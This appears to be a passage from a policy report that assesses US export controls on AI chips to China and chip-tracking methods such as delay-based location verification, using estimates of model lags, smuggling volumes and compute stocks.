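According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a longer lag for some skills, with six to seven months for cybersecurity, in a finding from October 2026, and about seven months for a visual reasoning test based on furniture assembly. Epoch AI also reports that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months.

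Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reports that the performance gap between the US and China has "effectively closed" and that the lead has changed hands several times since early 2025, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) puts the remaining difference at 2.7%. On Epoch AI's index, however, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. The two indexes use different tests, and a small difference in score can still take months to make up.

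The length of the lag also depends on how it is measured. The four-month lag of open-weight models corresponds to a gap of eight points on Epoch AI's index. But Epoch AI puts the frontier's average pace at 14 points a year, and at that pace eight points would take almost seven months. Both figures can be right if the leading models made large jumps shortly before the comparison. Public tests may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* compared them with private tests, which developers can't prepare for, and found that the gap was almost twice as large on the private ones.

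Chinese developers are less confident than the Stanford figures suggest. Early in 2026, Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, told a conference in Beijing that "the gap is actually widening", although he qualified this with a "may", according to GovConWire. He would have a reason to say this if he wanted more chips or state support.

Chinese developers' present lag of seven months doesn't show that export controls have failed. The effect of the controls is the difference between this lag and the lag without them, which nobody can observe. The controls account for all seven months if Chinese developers would otherwise have caught up, but they have had no effect on the lag if those developers would have been seven months behind anyway.

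A short lag can even occur alongside a severe shortage of compute. If the shortage alone caused the seven-month lag and the developer's compute didn't grow, the formula implies that the developer had half the compute it needed at g = 3, a fifth at g = 16 and an eleventh at g = 60. The faster followers can catch up, the less a lag in months reveals about how much compute they lack. DeepSeek's success is also weaker evidence against controls than it looks, because the company used H800 chips, which the rules allowed, so its results don't show what a capable team could have done with much less.

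The same caution applies to citing the lag as proof that controls work. In April 2026, Chan testified to a congressional committee that Chinese labs are short of compute because of limited capital as well as export controls. Developers in Europe and Japan can buy Nvidia's chips freely, but none has reached the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023, so access to chips is not enough to reach it.

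An assessor can reduce the uncertainty by checking whether Chinese developers' lag changes after a rule tightens or loosens, while accounting for stockpiled chips. Comparing Chinese developers that have data centres abroad with similar ones that don't would also help. Both methods are imperfect, but they give a better idea of what would have happened without the rule than a single gap in a model ranking does.

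### Is a delay worth having, and for whom?

The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues that the period before an ability spreads can give people time to understand it and to develop safety practices and defences. If defenders need 12 months to repair the software weaknesses that a new model can find, and criminals obtain an equally capable model after seven months, the unrepaired software is exposed to their attacks for five months. Delaying the criminals by three more months would cut the exposure to two months, and delaying them by five would eliminate it. A longer delay would add nothing, and if the defenders made no repairs, any delay would only postpone the attacks.

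The dispute over the impact of controls between rival states is largely about what AI will be able to do and how soon. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the chip controls matter because of advanced AI systems rather than semiconductors. If a system far more capable than any person is only a few years away, being some months ahead when it arrives could be decisive. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen advanced chip export controls* states the opposite case in its title. Without such a turning point, a rival that gets each system eight months late loses eight months of its benefits, while American firms lose sales.

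Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) questions whether a rival's best model is the right thing to measure. It argues that countries also compete over how quickly AI spreads through their economies, often through smaller models that don't need the most advanced chips. If so, delaying a rival's best model achieves less than supporters hope. But widespread use takes a lot of compute even when each model is small, so this argument weakens the case for controls less than it first appears to.

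A delay that benefits one party can be useless or harmful to another. Holding back Chinese developers doesn't make American systems safer unless American companies use their lead to take more care, and they could instead use it to justify going faster. Patients and businesses in the restricted country lose the benefits of better AI for as long as the delay lasts, even if they had nothing to do with the military uses that prompted the restrictions.

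Supporters of an international agreement have another reason to hesitate about export controls, because they need dangerous AI to keep requiring large clusters until governments can negotiate limits and check compliance. If the controls push developers to find and publish more efficient methods, they could shorten the time that large clusters remain necessary while lengthening China's lag. An assessor who wants to deny compute to China would record a gain of some months, but one who wants a verifiable treaty might record a loss.

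## How do export controls fare on the four criteria?

Export controls aim directly at denying compute to China, and unlike chip tracking, they have a track record of several years. That record is hard to interpret because the United States changed the rules almost every year, loosening some while tightening others.

### How a control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) starts with a list of products. Advanced AI chips appear mainly under classification number 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. The main entry for data-centre chips begins at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, a threshold BIS kept when it revised the rules in October 2023. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, more than three times that threshold.

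Any threshold gives chipmakers a reason to design a product that falls just below it. The original rule of October 2022 applied only to chips that were fast and could also exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia then sold China the H800, which had slower connections, and BIS removed the connection-speed test in October 2023.

Whether a listed chip needs a licence depends on its destination and recipient. China is in a group of countries under US arms embargoes, and the requirement also covers Chinese companies abroad, so a chip sent to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore needs a licence too. Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) dates that part of the control to November 2023. BIS restated it in May 2026 because many companies were no longer sure it applied.

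An exporter that needs a licence applies to BIS, which reviews the application under a published policy. A presumption of denial means officials will normally refuse the licence, while case-by-case review leaves the outcome open. For the five countries added in November 2026, BIS considers the effect on US security and foreign policy, the quality of the country's own export controls, and the country's cooperation with BIS on enforcement, according to National Law Review (2026).

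The US keeps its authority over chips made abroad with US technology even after a foreign company builds them into a server, so a buyer can't avoid the rules by having the server assembled in Malaysia.

### From October 2022 to November 2026

The most ambitious version of the controls was never enforced. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the weights of closed AI models. Most companies had to comply by 15 May 2025, but on 13 May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that industry, allies and partner countries had protested.

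BIS left the rule in its regulations for another 18 months. During that time the regulations required a licence for every country, but BIS enforced the requirement only for certain destinations and for companies based in China and other embargoed countries. Malaysia and Singapore were not among those destinations, so a company there with no Chinese parent could buy advanced chips without a licence.

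In January 2026 the administration loosened the controls on China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. To protect American buyers, the conditions in the Federal Register (2026) require an exporter to show that sales to China won't take factory capacity from US customers, and they limit its shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what it ships to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer also has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. According to Chatham House, the United States added a 25% tariff.

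The cap was generous, allowing 900,000 H200-equivalents by a CNAS estimate cited in *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips by May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. If most of those chips were in the H200's class, the approvals had used up almost all of the allowance within four months, before any chips had shipped. Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China.

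The November 2026 rule tightened the controls again by restricting remote use and requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" as the reason for the licence requirement. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting other officials. Recipients with a US headquarters or parent company are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports on what it shipped, how much and to whom.

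### The United Arab Emirates

The November rule's own summary names the five countries but not the UAE, whereas Holland & Knight list the UAE as a sixth destination, with an exception for preapproved entities. An earlier BIS rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, July 2026), explains most of the difference. It moved the UAE into a more trusted group for many goods but kept the licence requirement for advanced chips.

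UAE government agencies and companies on an approved list can receive the chips without a licence. State-owned corporations don't count as government agencies. The approved list includes certain American AI companies and their local subsidiaries, as well as two AI companies based in the UAE. Those two must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again. Every end user in a transaction has to qualify, so an approved company can't buy chips for an unapproved one.

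The July rule relied on the worldwide licence requirement, which was still in the regulations. When BIS repealed that requirement in November, it probably had to add the UAE separately to keep the arrangement going, which would explain why Holland & Knight count it as new. Approval also doesn't lift restrictions based on how a buyer uses the chips, so an approved company in the UAE would still need permission to serve Chinese customers above the limit for remote use.

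### Two bills that would tighten the controls

The AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act are meant to pass with the defence bill. Congress had not voted on that bill when Eastland reported on 4 December 2026.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban the sale of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell, which is one generation ahead of the H200, to China and other countries of concern. The length of the ban isn't settled. Eastland gives it as at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe the updated version as permanent. The shorter period matches the list of provisions that the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jim Banks (2026), published in July. A news report republished on his website (Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) adds that negotiators had already cut it from two years.

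President Trump already opposes selling Blackwell chips to China, so the ban would change little at first. It would mainly prevent him or a successor from trading the policy away during the period it covers. Other provisions could matter sooner. According to the sponsor's list of provisions, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that exports of weaker chips, such as the H200, won't reduce American supply or give unauthorised users remote access.

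According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), the version introduced in the House would also give Congress 30 days to block certain licences by joint resolution. A House committee approved that version 42 to 2. But a president can veto a joint resolution, so in practice Congress would need a two-thirds majority to block a licence the White House wanted to grant.

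The MATCH Act would tighten the limits on chipmaking machines, including those made by ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron. It could affect China's own chip output more than any ban on finished chips would.

### How many chips get through?

The licensing system works well for large companies that ship under their own names. Its weakness is diversion, which several groups have tried to measure.

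CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers who stated their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per listing for servers and 400 for separate cards. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) started with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents documented in indictments and investigative reporting, then added an allowance for undetected smuggling. A later analysis, listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* reports that the Financial Times used sales contracts and company documents to value the trade.

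| Estimate | Period | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, online listings | December 2024 | About 100,000 H100s in stock | Sellers may exaggerate or list the same chips twice |
| Financial Times, documents and interviews | Three months of 2025 | $1 billion of Nvidia chips | Covers only the sales that reporters could trace |
| Epoch AI, documented cases plus an allowance | Up to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) | The undetected share is a judgement |
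| Epoch AI, customs records | 2024–25 | China recorded $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, and Malaysia only $0.6 billion | Lawful trade through a third country can also produce a mismatch |

These figures are compatible, since they cover different periods and routes. If every smuggled chip cost $50,000 including its share of the server, the $3.2 billion gap in the customs records would represent 64,000 chips, or about a tenth of Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000. That is the best available estimate, but the range around it is wide enough to change the conclusion. Epoch AI's numbers imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through lawful purchase and domestic production. Smuggled chips would then make up between a fifth and more than half of all Chinese AI compute, with a central estimate of about a third.

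Prosecutions are a poor guide to how many violations occur. They include only the cases that investigators found and thought they could prove, and an indictment is only an accusation. Prosecutions are also slow. The Megaspeed case, for example, had been with the Justice Department for about a year before the company was added to the Entity List.

The five-country licences should make it harder to smuggle chips through front companies, a common method. Before November, a front company in Malaysia could order chips without asking the US government, but now it has to apply for a licence and name the end user. Smugglers can still move to a country that isn't on the list or buy from an exempt American company. BIS can add countries, but customs data and court cases tend to reveal a new route only after smugglers have moved many chips through it. Each new licence requirement also adds work for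 an enforcement staff that was already too small.

BIS can count the H200s licensed for sale to China as they leave, but it has little power inside China to check whether a buyer screens its remote users. Export controls are therefore highly feasible for stopping open sales, moderately feasible for stopping diversion through third countries, and barely feasible for governing chips that the United States has allowed into China.

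### Who accepts the controls?

American technology companies have mostly opposed tighter rules. The report on Banks's website found significant industry opposition to all three chip bills in July 2026, although lobbying differed from bill to bill. By December, Nvidia's position was less clear. Huang told a Senate hearing that the most advanced chips should go to American companies, and Banks reminded him that Nvidia had fought a bill with that purpose a year earlier.

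The American government itself is divided. BIS (2026) describes the November rule, which its own officials will have to run, as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale take this as a sign of disagreement between agencies over whether to issue the rule. Officials who doubt a rule can weaken it through slow reviews or generous licences, so their acceptance matters even when the legal authority is clear.

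Chinese companies and their government have different interests. Tencent and Alibaba would presumably have used large numbers of H200s, but Beijing also wants customers for Huawei's chips and has publicly questioned the safety of Nvidia's. Unlike a ban, licensed sales depend on Chinese companies wanting the chips and Beijing letting them buy.

Allied governments can weaken the controls by permitting sales that Washington forbids. Chatham House argues that the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan need a stable American position to plan around but have had to follow a series of reversals. The November rule also affects friendly countries that had little to do with smuggling. Holland & Knight points out that chip designers based in Israel can't become "authorized" under the new rules, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually.

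The five newly covered countries bear the most visible burden. A Malaysian company that wants to build a data centre in Johor now needs an American licence for its chips, while an American company building there doesn't. This makes enforcement easier, because BIS can more easily punish an American company, but it also gives American cloud firms an advantage in foreign markets.

Shortly before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister announced a plan to make data centres disclose their chip imports. The plan suggests some willingness to cooperate, but it may also reflect fear of the consequences of refusing. BIS says that countries that tolerate evasion, or companies involved in it, could face measures including import restrictions, a lower status in the control system and temporary export bans. Such threats can produce cooperation quickly, but a government that cooperates out of fear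 may do no more than it has to.

### Lost sales, retaliation and Chinese substitutes

Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China. But it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland, so the controls have reduced the trade without ending it. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, the 880,000 approved H200s would bring in another $22 billion.

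Not all of that is a loss to Nvidia. If customers elsewhere want more chips than TSMC can make, Nvidia can sell them the chips it can't sell in China, and it loses only the difference in price. The H200 rule's protections for American customers are based on the assumption that supply is short. Once supply caught up with demand, Nvidia would lose the sales themselves. Equipment makers such as ASML are more exposed, because no other country is likely to build enough new factories to replace China's orders quickly.

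China has responded with export controls of its own. In December 2024 it banned sales of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, to the United States. The ban came a day after Washington announced the changes in BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), which extended the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. The timing suggests retaliation. China suspended the ban in November 2025 during a wider trade truce, which shows that such harm can be reversed, but in the meantime the ban also hurt American manufacturers outside the chip industry. A fair estimate of the risk of retaliation has to cover everything China could withhold, which goes far beyond its purchases from Nvidia.

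The lasting harm would be substitution, in which a country replaces restricted chips with its own. Chatham House cites Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a phone released in 2023 that alarmed American security officials because earlier controls had failed to prevent it. But a phone needs only one main processor and an AI cluster needs tens of thousands, so being able to make an advanced chip doesn't prove that a country can make enough of them.

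According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, US controls on chipmaking equipment make it more expensive for China to manufacture AI chips in the necessary quantities, and software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented compared with Nvidia's. Epoch AI therefore expected that, for at least a few years, Chinese developers would still prefer to train on Western chips whenever they could get them.

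A sales ban that forces Chinese developers onto Huawei's chips helps Huawei fix its software, because software improves when thousands of programmers have to use it and report its faults. But Huawei can't use the money from those developers to buy the lithography machines that ASML is barred from selling it.

### How large is the gap in computing power?

Researchers usually state national totals in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains the method, which divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. Like TPP, this measure leaves out memory. It also leaves out software, so it probably overstates the performance of Chinese chips.

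If Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling is right, China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The five largest American owners had nearly 11 million, which was 71% of the world total of about 15 million and between five and six times China's total.

The gap in new production is much larger. IFP's range of 21 to 49 times for 2026, which assumes no exports or smuggling, means China would get 2% to 5% of the American amount. The lower figure Feith cites is for Huawei alone, so it is compatible with IFP's range. The gap in installed chips is smaller because China's stock includes American chips that it bought before the rules tightened or smuggled in afterwards. If the controls held from now on, the ratio between the two countries' stocks would move towards the ratio of their production, leaving China much further behind in quantity than it is today.

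Zhipu's founder has suggested that the gap with American models may be widening, but export controls don't explain all of Chinese developers' shortage of compute. Chinese labs are also short of capital, as Chan told Congress, and being allowed to buy more chips doesn't help a company that can't afford them.

The delay formula also gives a rough comparison between policies, assuming a developer's compute would otherwise stay constant. If all 880,000 approved chips had arrived and matched the H200, they would have raised China's compute by almost half. That increase equals about four months of progress if the compute requirement falls threefold a year, and two months if it falls tenfold. Halving past smuggling would have reduced China's compute by about 18%, which equals a delay of two months at the threefold rate and one month at the tenfold rate.

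These delays are short, but the effect on how many users China can serve or automated workers it can run doesn't fade in the same way. An extra 880,000 chips would let Chinese companies run almost 50% more copies of any model they had. That advantage shrinks only as the rest of the world adds chips. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, the same amount of computing power makes up only 40% as large a share of quarterly world sales one year later.

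### The case for tight controls

Even if tight export controls delay China's best model only briefly, supporters can make the better argument that the controls limit how many copies China can run. A country running five or twenty times as many copies of a similar model as its rival would have an advantage in cyber operations, weapons research or designing the next model. China can't soon close that gap with its own factories because it lacks the chipmaking machines. American chipmakers would lose little by not selling to China, as long as buyers elsewhere want the same chips.

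Critics answer that the quantity of compute matters less than supporters think, and that the controls reduce it less than one would expect from the rules. Chatham House argues that developers respond to scarcity by making their models more efficient, as DeepSeek did, and that the illegal trade is growing faster than the system built to stop it. Epoch AI's central estimate is that, by the end of 2025, China had obtained more than half as much compute through smuggling as it had lawfully.

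This reply is strongest on enforcement. Its point about efficiency is weaker, because American developers can copy the efficient methods that Chinese companies publish and run them on more chips. A control that smugglers get around still reduces supply if buyers have to pay them a premium, although nobody has measured by how much.

### The case for selling more

Those who favour sales accept that American chips would help Chinese AI in the short run, but they are concerned with who will supply China in ten years. Every developer that trains on Nvidia's chips writes code for Nvidia's software and gives Huawei neither revenue nor bug reports. A ban removes Huawei's strongest competitor from its home market, and once Huawei has good chips and software, it can sell both abroad. By then the United States would have lost its customers and its ability to control them. Those who favour sales argue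 that selling chips a generation old, with a cap and a tax, would keep China dependent on American technology while limiting the short-run help to a tolerable level.

The time horizon matters a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose Chinese factories make 200,000 H100-equivalents in the first year, and their output grows 2.5-fold a year without American sales. If American companies sell 900,000 chips a year to China, weaker demand for Chinese chips slows that growth to 1.5-fold.

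| Year | Chinese supply without US sales | Chinese output with US sales | Chinese supply with US sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 1,100,000 |
| 2 | 500,000 | 300,000 | 1,200,000 |
| 3 | 1,250,000 | 450,000 | 1,350,000 |
| 4 | 3,125,000 | 675,000 | 1,575,000 |
| 5 | 7,812,500 | 1,012,500 | 1,912,500 |

With the sales, China gets more new chips in each of the first three years than it would without them, and fewer from the fourth year on. Its total stock of chips is still slightly larger after four years but much smaller after five. On these assumptions, someone who expects the decisive period for AI within three years should oppose the sales, and someone who expects it in ten years should favour them.

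The reply is that the example assumes without proof that demand sets the pace of Chinese production. If a lack of lithography machines and memory sets the pace, output might grow 1.5-fold a year with or without competition from Nvidia. American sales would then add 900,000 chips every year without slowing Chinese production. Beijing could also protect Huawei's market by telling companies to buy Chinese chips whatever the United States offers. The H200 episode somewhat supports this, since the approved chips had not been delivered by May, but the reasons remain unclear.

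### The forecasts on which they part

Both sides want the United States to keep its lead and can agree on most of the current numbers, but they disagree, mainly about what will happen next.

A clearer forecast of Chinese chip output would change most people's views on export controls. The best evidence would be how many working chips Huawei delivers each year, and whether that number grows faster or slower when Washington allows or blocks chip sales to China. So far, US policy has changed too often to test this cleanly. The MATCH Act also matters to this forecast, because stronger equipment controls would make a chip ban safer for the United States in the long run. If China could build its own lithography machines, that protection would disappear and the case for selling chips to China would be stronger.

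A second disagreement is about timing. Three years of extra Chinese compute is a small drawback if AI develops gradually, but possibly a disastrous one if systems that can do most AI research arrive in 2028. People can therefore disagree about the H200 even if they agree about Huawei.

They also disagree about how well the United States will enforce whatever rule it chooses. People who expect smuggling to fall, for instance because the new licences work or because Congress pays for more agents, have the most reason to favour tight controls. Someone who expects smugglers to keep bringing in several hundred thousand chips a year might prefer licensed sales, which at least leave a record of the buyers and bring in money for the Treasury. But licensed chips would replace only some of the smuggled ones, because smugglers also carry Blackwell chips, which no licence allows. Demand for those would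 remain however many H200s Nvidia could sell.

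## How does chip tracking fare on the four criteria?

Export controls determine who may receive a chip but give officials little information about where it goes afterwards. Chip tracking could supply that information, although most forms of it can't stop a smuggled chip from working. Congress is close to requiring tracking for exported AI chips, and Nvidia has begun to demand it from some foreign customers.

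### From a sales register to an operating licence

The simplest forms of tracking leave the chip alone, while the most intrusive ones control what its owner can do with it.

| Form of tracking | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sales register | Sellers and buyers record who holds each chip | Transfers that nobody reports |
| On-site inspection | An inspector visits the data centre and counts the chips | Anything that happens between visits |
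| Remote video check | Staff walk through the building with a camera while an auditor directs them | Staged or AI-generated footage |
| Location verification | A server measures how quickly the chip answers a message | Chips that are switched off or disconnected |
| On-chip metering | The chip counts its operations and reports the total | What the operations were for |
| Operating licence | The chip slows down or stops unless someone renews its licence | Chips whose owner has broken the lock |

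These forms of chip tracking work better together. A location check can identify a chip, for example, but a regulator also needs a register to know who should have it and where it should be. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* therefore suggests pairing the two.

An inspector's count shows only where chips are on the day of the visit. Jensen Huang defended Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, the Singapore customer now on the Entity List, by saying that Nvidia had counted all of its processors there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia as Chinese chip*. Even an accurate count wouldn't show where the chips went the following week. Inspections are also weaker if the owner knows when to expect them.

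On-chip metering would measure use instead of location. Each chip would count its operations, sign the total with a secret key and send it to a regulator, who would add up the totals for a whole cluster. At full 16-bit speed an H100 performs about 8.5 × 10^19 operations a day, so 10,000 of them would take about 117 days to reach 10^26. The regulator would see each counter rise by 10^22, but couldn't tell from this whether the chips had trained one large model or spent four months answering customers' questions. Reports on how much data the chips exchanged would help, because training spreads one task over many chips, but they would also reveal more about the owner's business. The technology still needs research.

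Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, plans to propose operating licences in 2027, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Each advanced processor would have to verify its licence before it could connect.

### How delay-based location verification works

Satellite navigation is a poor way to locate AI chips. The signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, and an owner can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The leading alternative measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

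1. A trusted "landmark" server, whose location the regulator knows, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it, and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows which chip replied.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

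The number has to be random so that nobody can prepare the reply in advance. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, and they have to travel both ways:

greatest distance = round-trip time in milliseconds × 200 km ÷ 2

A round trip of 5 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 500 km of the server, and 20 milliseconds puts it within 2,000 km. The chip is probably much closer, because signing the number and passing through network equipment take up part of that time. A determined owner could use a radio link, which carries signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious regulator would raise the 500 km limit to 750 km.

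A fast reply proves that the signing key is nearby because no signal can travel faster than light. Johor, the centre of Malaysia's data-centre industry, is roughly 2,000 km from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, so a chip that answers a server in Johor within 5 milliseconds can't be in China. A slow reply doesn't show where the chip is, since a 40-millisecond reply could come from Shenzhen or from a nearby building with a poor connection.

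The method is harder to use near a border. Hanoi is only about 150 km from China, so a server there would need a chip's reply within about one millisecond to rule out a radio link to a chip across the border. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That would be enough for Hanoi only if the connection there came close to the best case.

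Regulators can avoid many false alarms by repeating the test and keeping the fastest result. If congestion slows half of all replies at random, ten replies in a row will all be slow only about one time in a thousand. But delays often aren't random. If a data centre's connection always takes a roundabout route, all its chips will fail every test and look suspicious. A landmark server closer to the data centre would solve this. Otherwise, officials should treat a slow reply as a reason to investigate further, not as evidence of smuggling.

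A chip in storage can't respond to a location check because it has no power or connection. Avellar notes that delay-based checks reveal little while chips are being shipped or warehoused. This is a serious gap because smuggling typically happens in transit, according to Transformer. The first sign of a diverted chip is likely to be a missing response, but a lawful buyer's chip would also fail to respond if the building meant to house it weren't finished. A regulator could set a deadline, such as 90 days after export, by which each chip has to respond from the approved site or the owner has to show it to an inspector.

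A related method checks whether neighbouring systems are still together, but not where they are. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* argues that a smuggler would then have to move the whole group. That would stop someone from selling a few servers out of a large cluster. It would do less against the biggest smugglers, because some shipments of 10,000 chips go straight into a data centre, Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer.

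### What tests on Nvidia chips have established

Researchers have demonstrated delay-based verification on Nvidia's H100, using Google's cloud servers as landmarks. Transformer calls the demonstration successful but reports neither who ran it nor how accurately it located the chips. The demonstration therefore supports the claim that the chip can perform its role in verification, but provides little evidence about the error rate in ordinary use.

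The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret. Someone who extracted the key could put it in a cheap computer in Malaysia, which would answer every test promptly while the chip was being used in China. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a processor by its hardware characteristics, which are harder to copy than a key. Their prototype recognised previously seen processors with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

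The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports compulsory tracking, concedes that software checks are easier to deceive than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that a large smuggling operation would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. That argument holds only if smugglers have to attack each chip separately, which a shared software flaw would make unnecessary.

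The largest test so far is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia presented it in December 2025, mainly as a tool for managing data centres, and made it generally available in May 2026. Customers install an open-source program that reads data from the chips in their servers and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The data include power use, temperature and network delay, as CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026) reports.

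The two accounts differ on how well the software can prove that the data are genuine. CafeF says every Nvidia data-centre processor has a built-in certificate, which the system uses to sign the data. TecnoAndroid reports that the software supports cryptographic attestation only for the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. If TecnoAndroid is right, data from H100s and H200s are harder to verify, because those chips belong to the generation before Blackwell.

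### From "untested" to compulsory

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed compulsory tracking as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). But Foster says that in technical discussions Nvidia's representatives responded, "yeah, of course we can do this", although they put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account.

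On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, and most are much smaller than Amazon or Microsoft. The software will let them prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 processors, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026).

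The announcement makes Foster's account more believable and the word "infeasible" harder to defend. "Untested" is still partly true. Nearly all the owners of those 100,000 processors chose to install the software, so its use so far shows only that it works for customers who cooperate. The software also probably covers at most a few per cent of the computing power of Nvidia chips, which was equivalent to roughly nine million H100s at the start of 2026.

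Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chip generations it covers, how it will establish locations during audits or what happens to companies that refuse. One possible penalty is being denied official partner status. Under an earlier, narrower requirement, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to join Fleet Intelligence to get that status, which brings preferred access to chips, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware.

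Preferred access is a strong incentive for a company that wants to keep buying chips, but not for a front company that intends to place one order and disappear. Such a company might not be a neocloud at all if it claims to be buying servers for its own use. When Fleet Intelligence was wholly voluntary, Jacobs wrote in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to take part. The new requirement only partly addresses that objection.

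Cost is not a serious obstacle. IAPS estimates that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That looks optimistic compared with another IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. But even the highest figure is only $12.50 per chip per year if spread over a million chips. CSET also found that signal-based location checks were the cheapest option, according to Infobae.

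Location verification is feasible now for cloud companies that want to stay on good terms with Nvidia. It would probably catch careless smugglers and raise costs for more careful ones, but nobody has shown that it can withstand attacks by a state that has physical possession of the chips.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would make some form of tracking a condition of exporting AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, after a congressional report concluded that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. As of 4 December, it was awaiting a vote as part of the annual defence bill.

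The name "chip tracking bill" is slightly misleading, because the chip itself need not report anything. Huizenga's version of June 2026 gives the Commerce Department four options:

- regular audits or counts at the approved site
- certified statements that all chips are accounted for, from an American company or another that the department considers reliable
- location checks by a landmark server
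- any other method that can show with significant confidence that the chips haven't gone to a forbidden destination

The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) already contained a similar list of methods, so the methods were chosen within about two months of the bill's introduction. Huizenga's version doesn't direct the department to require hardware changes, and it exempts chips inside the United States.

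If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the department would have to recommend methods by late July 2027, propose rules by late September and require tracking by the end of the year. The bill's original version allowed only 180 days. At the recent pace of growth, the world's AI compute would more than triple during the year of preparation. Stronger methods could take until the end of 2030, since the department would have two years to assess them and up to two more to require them.

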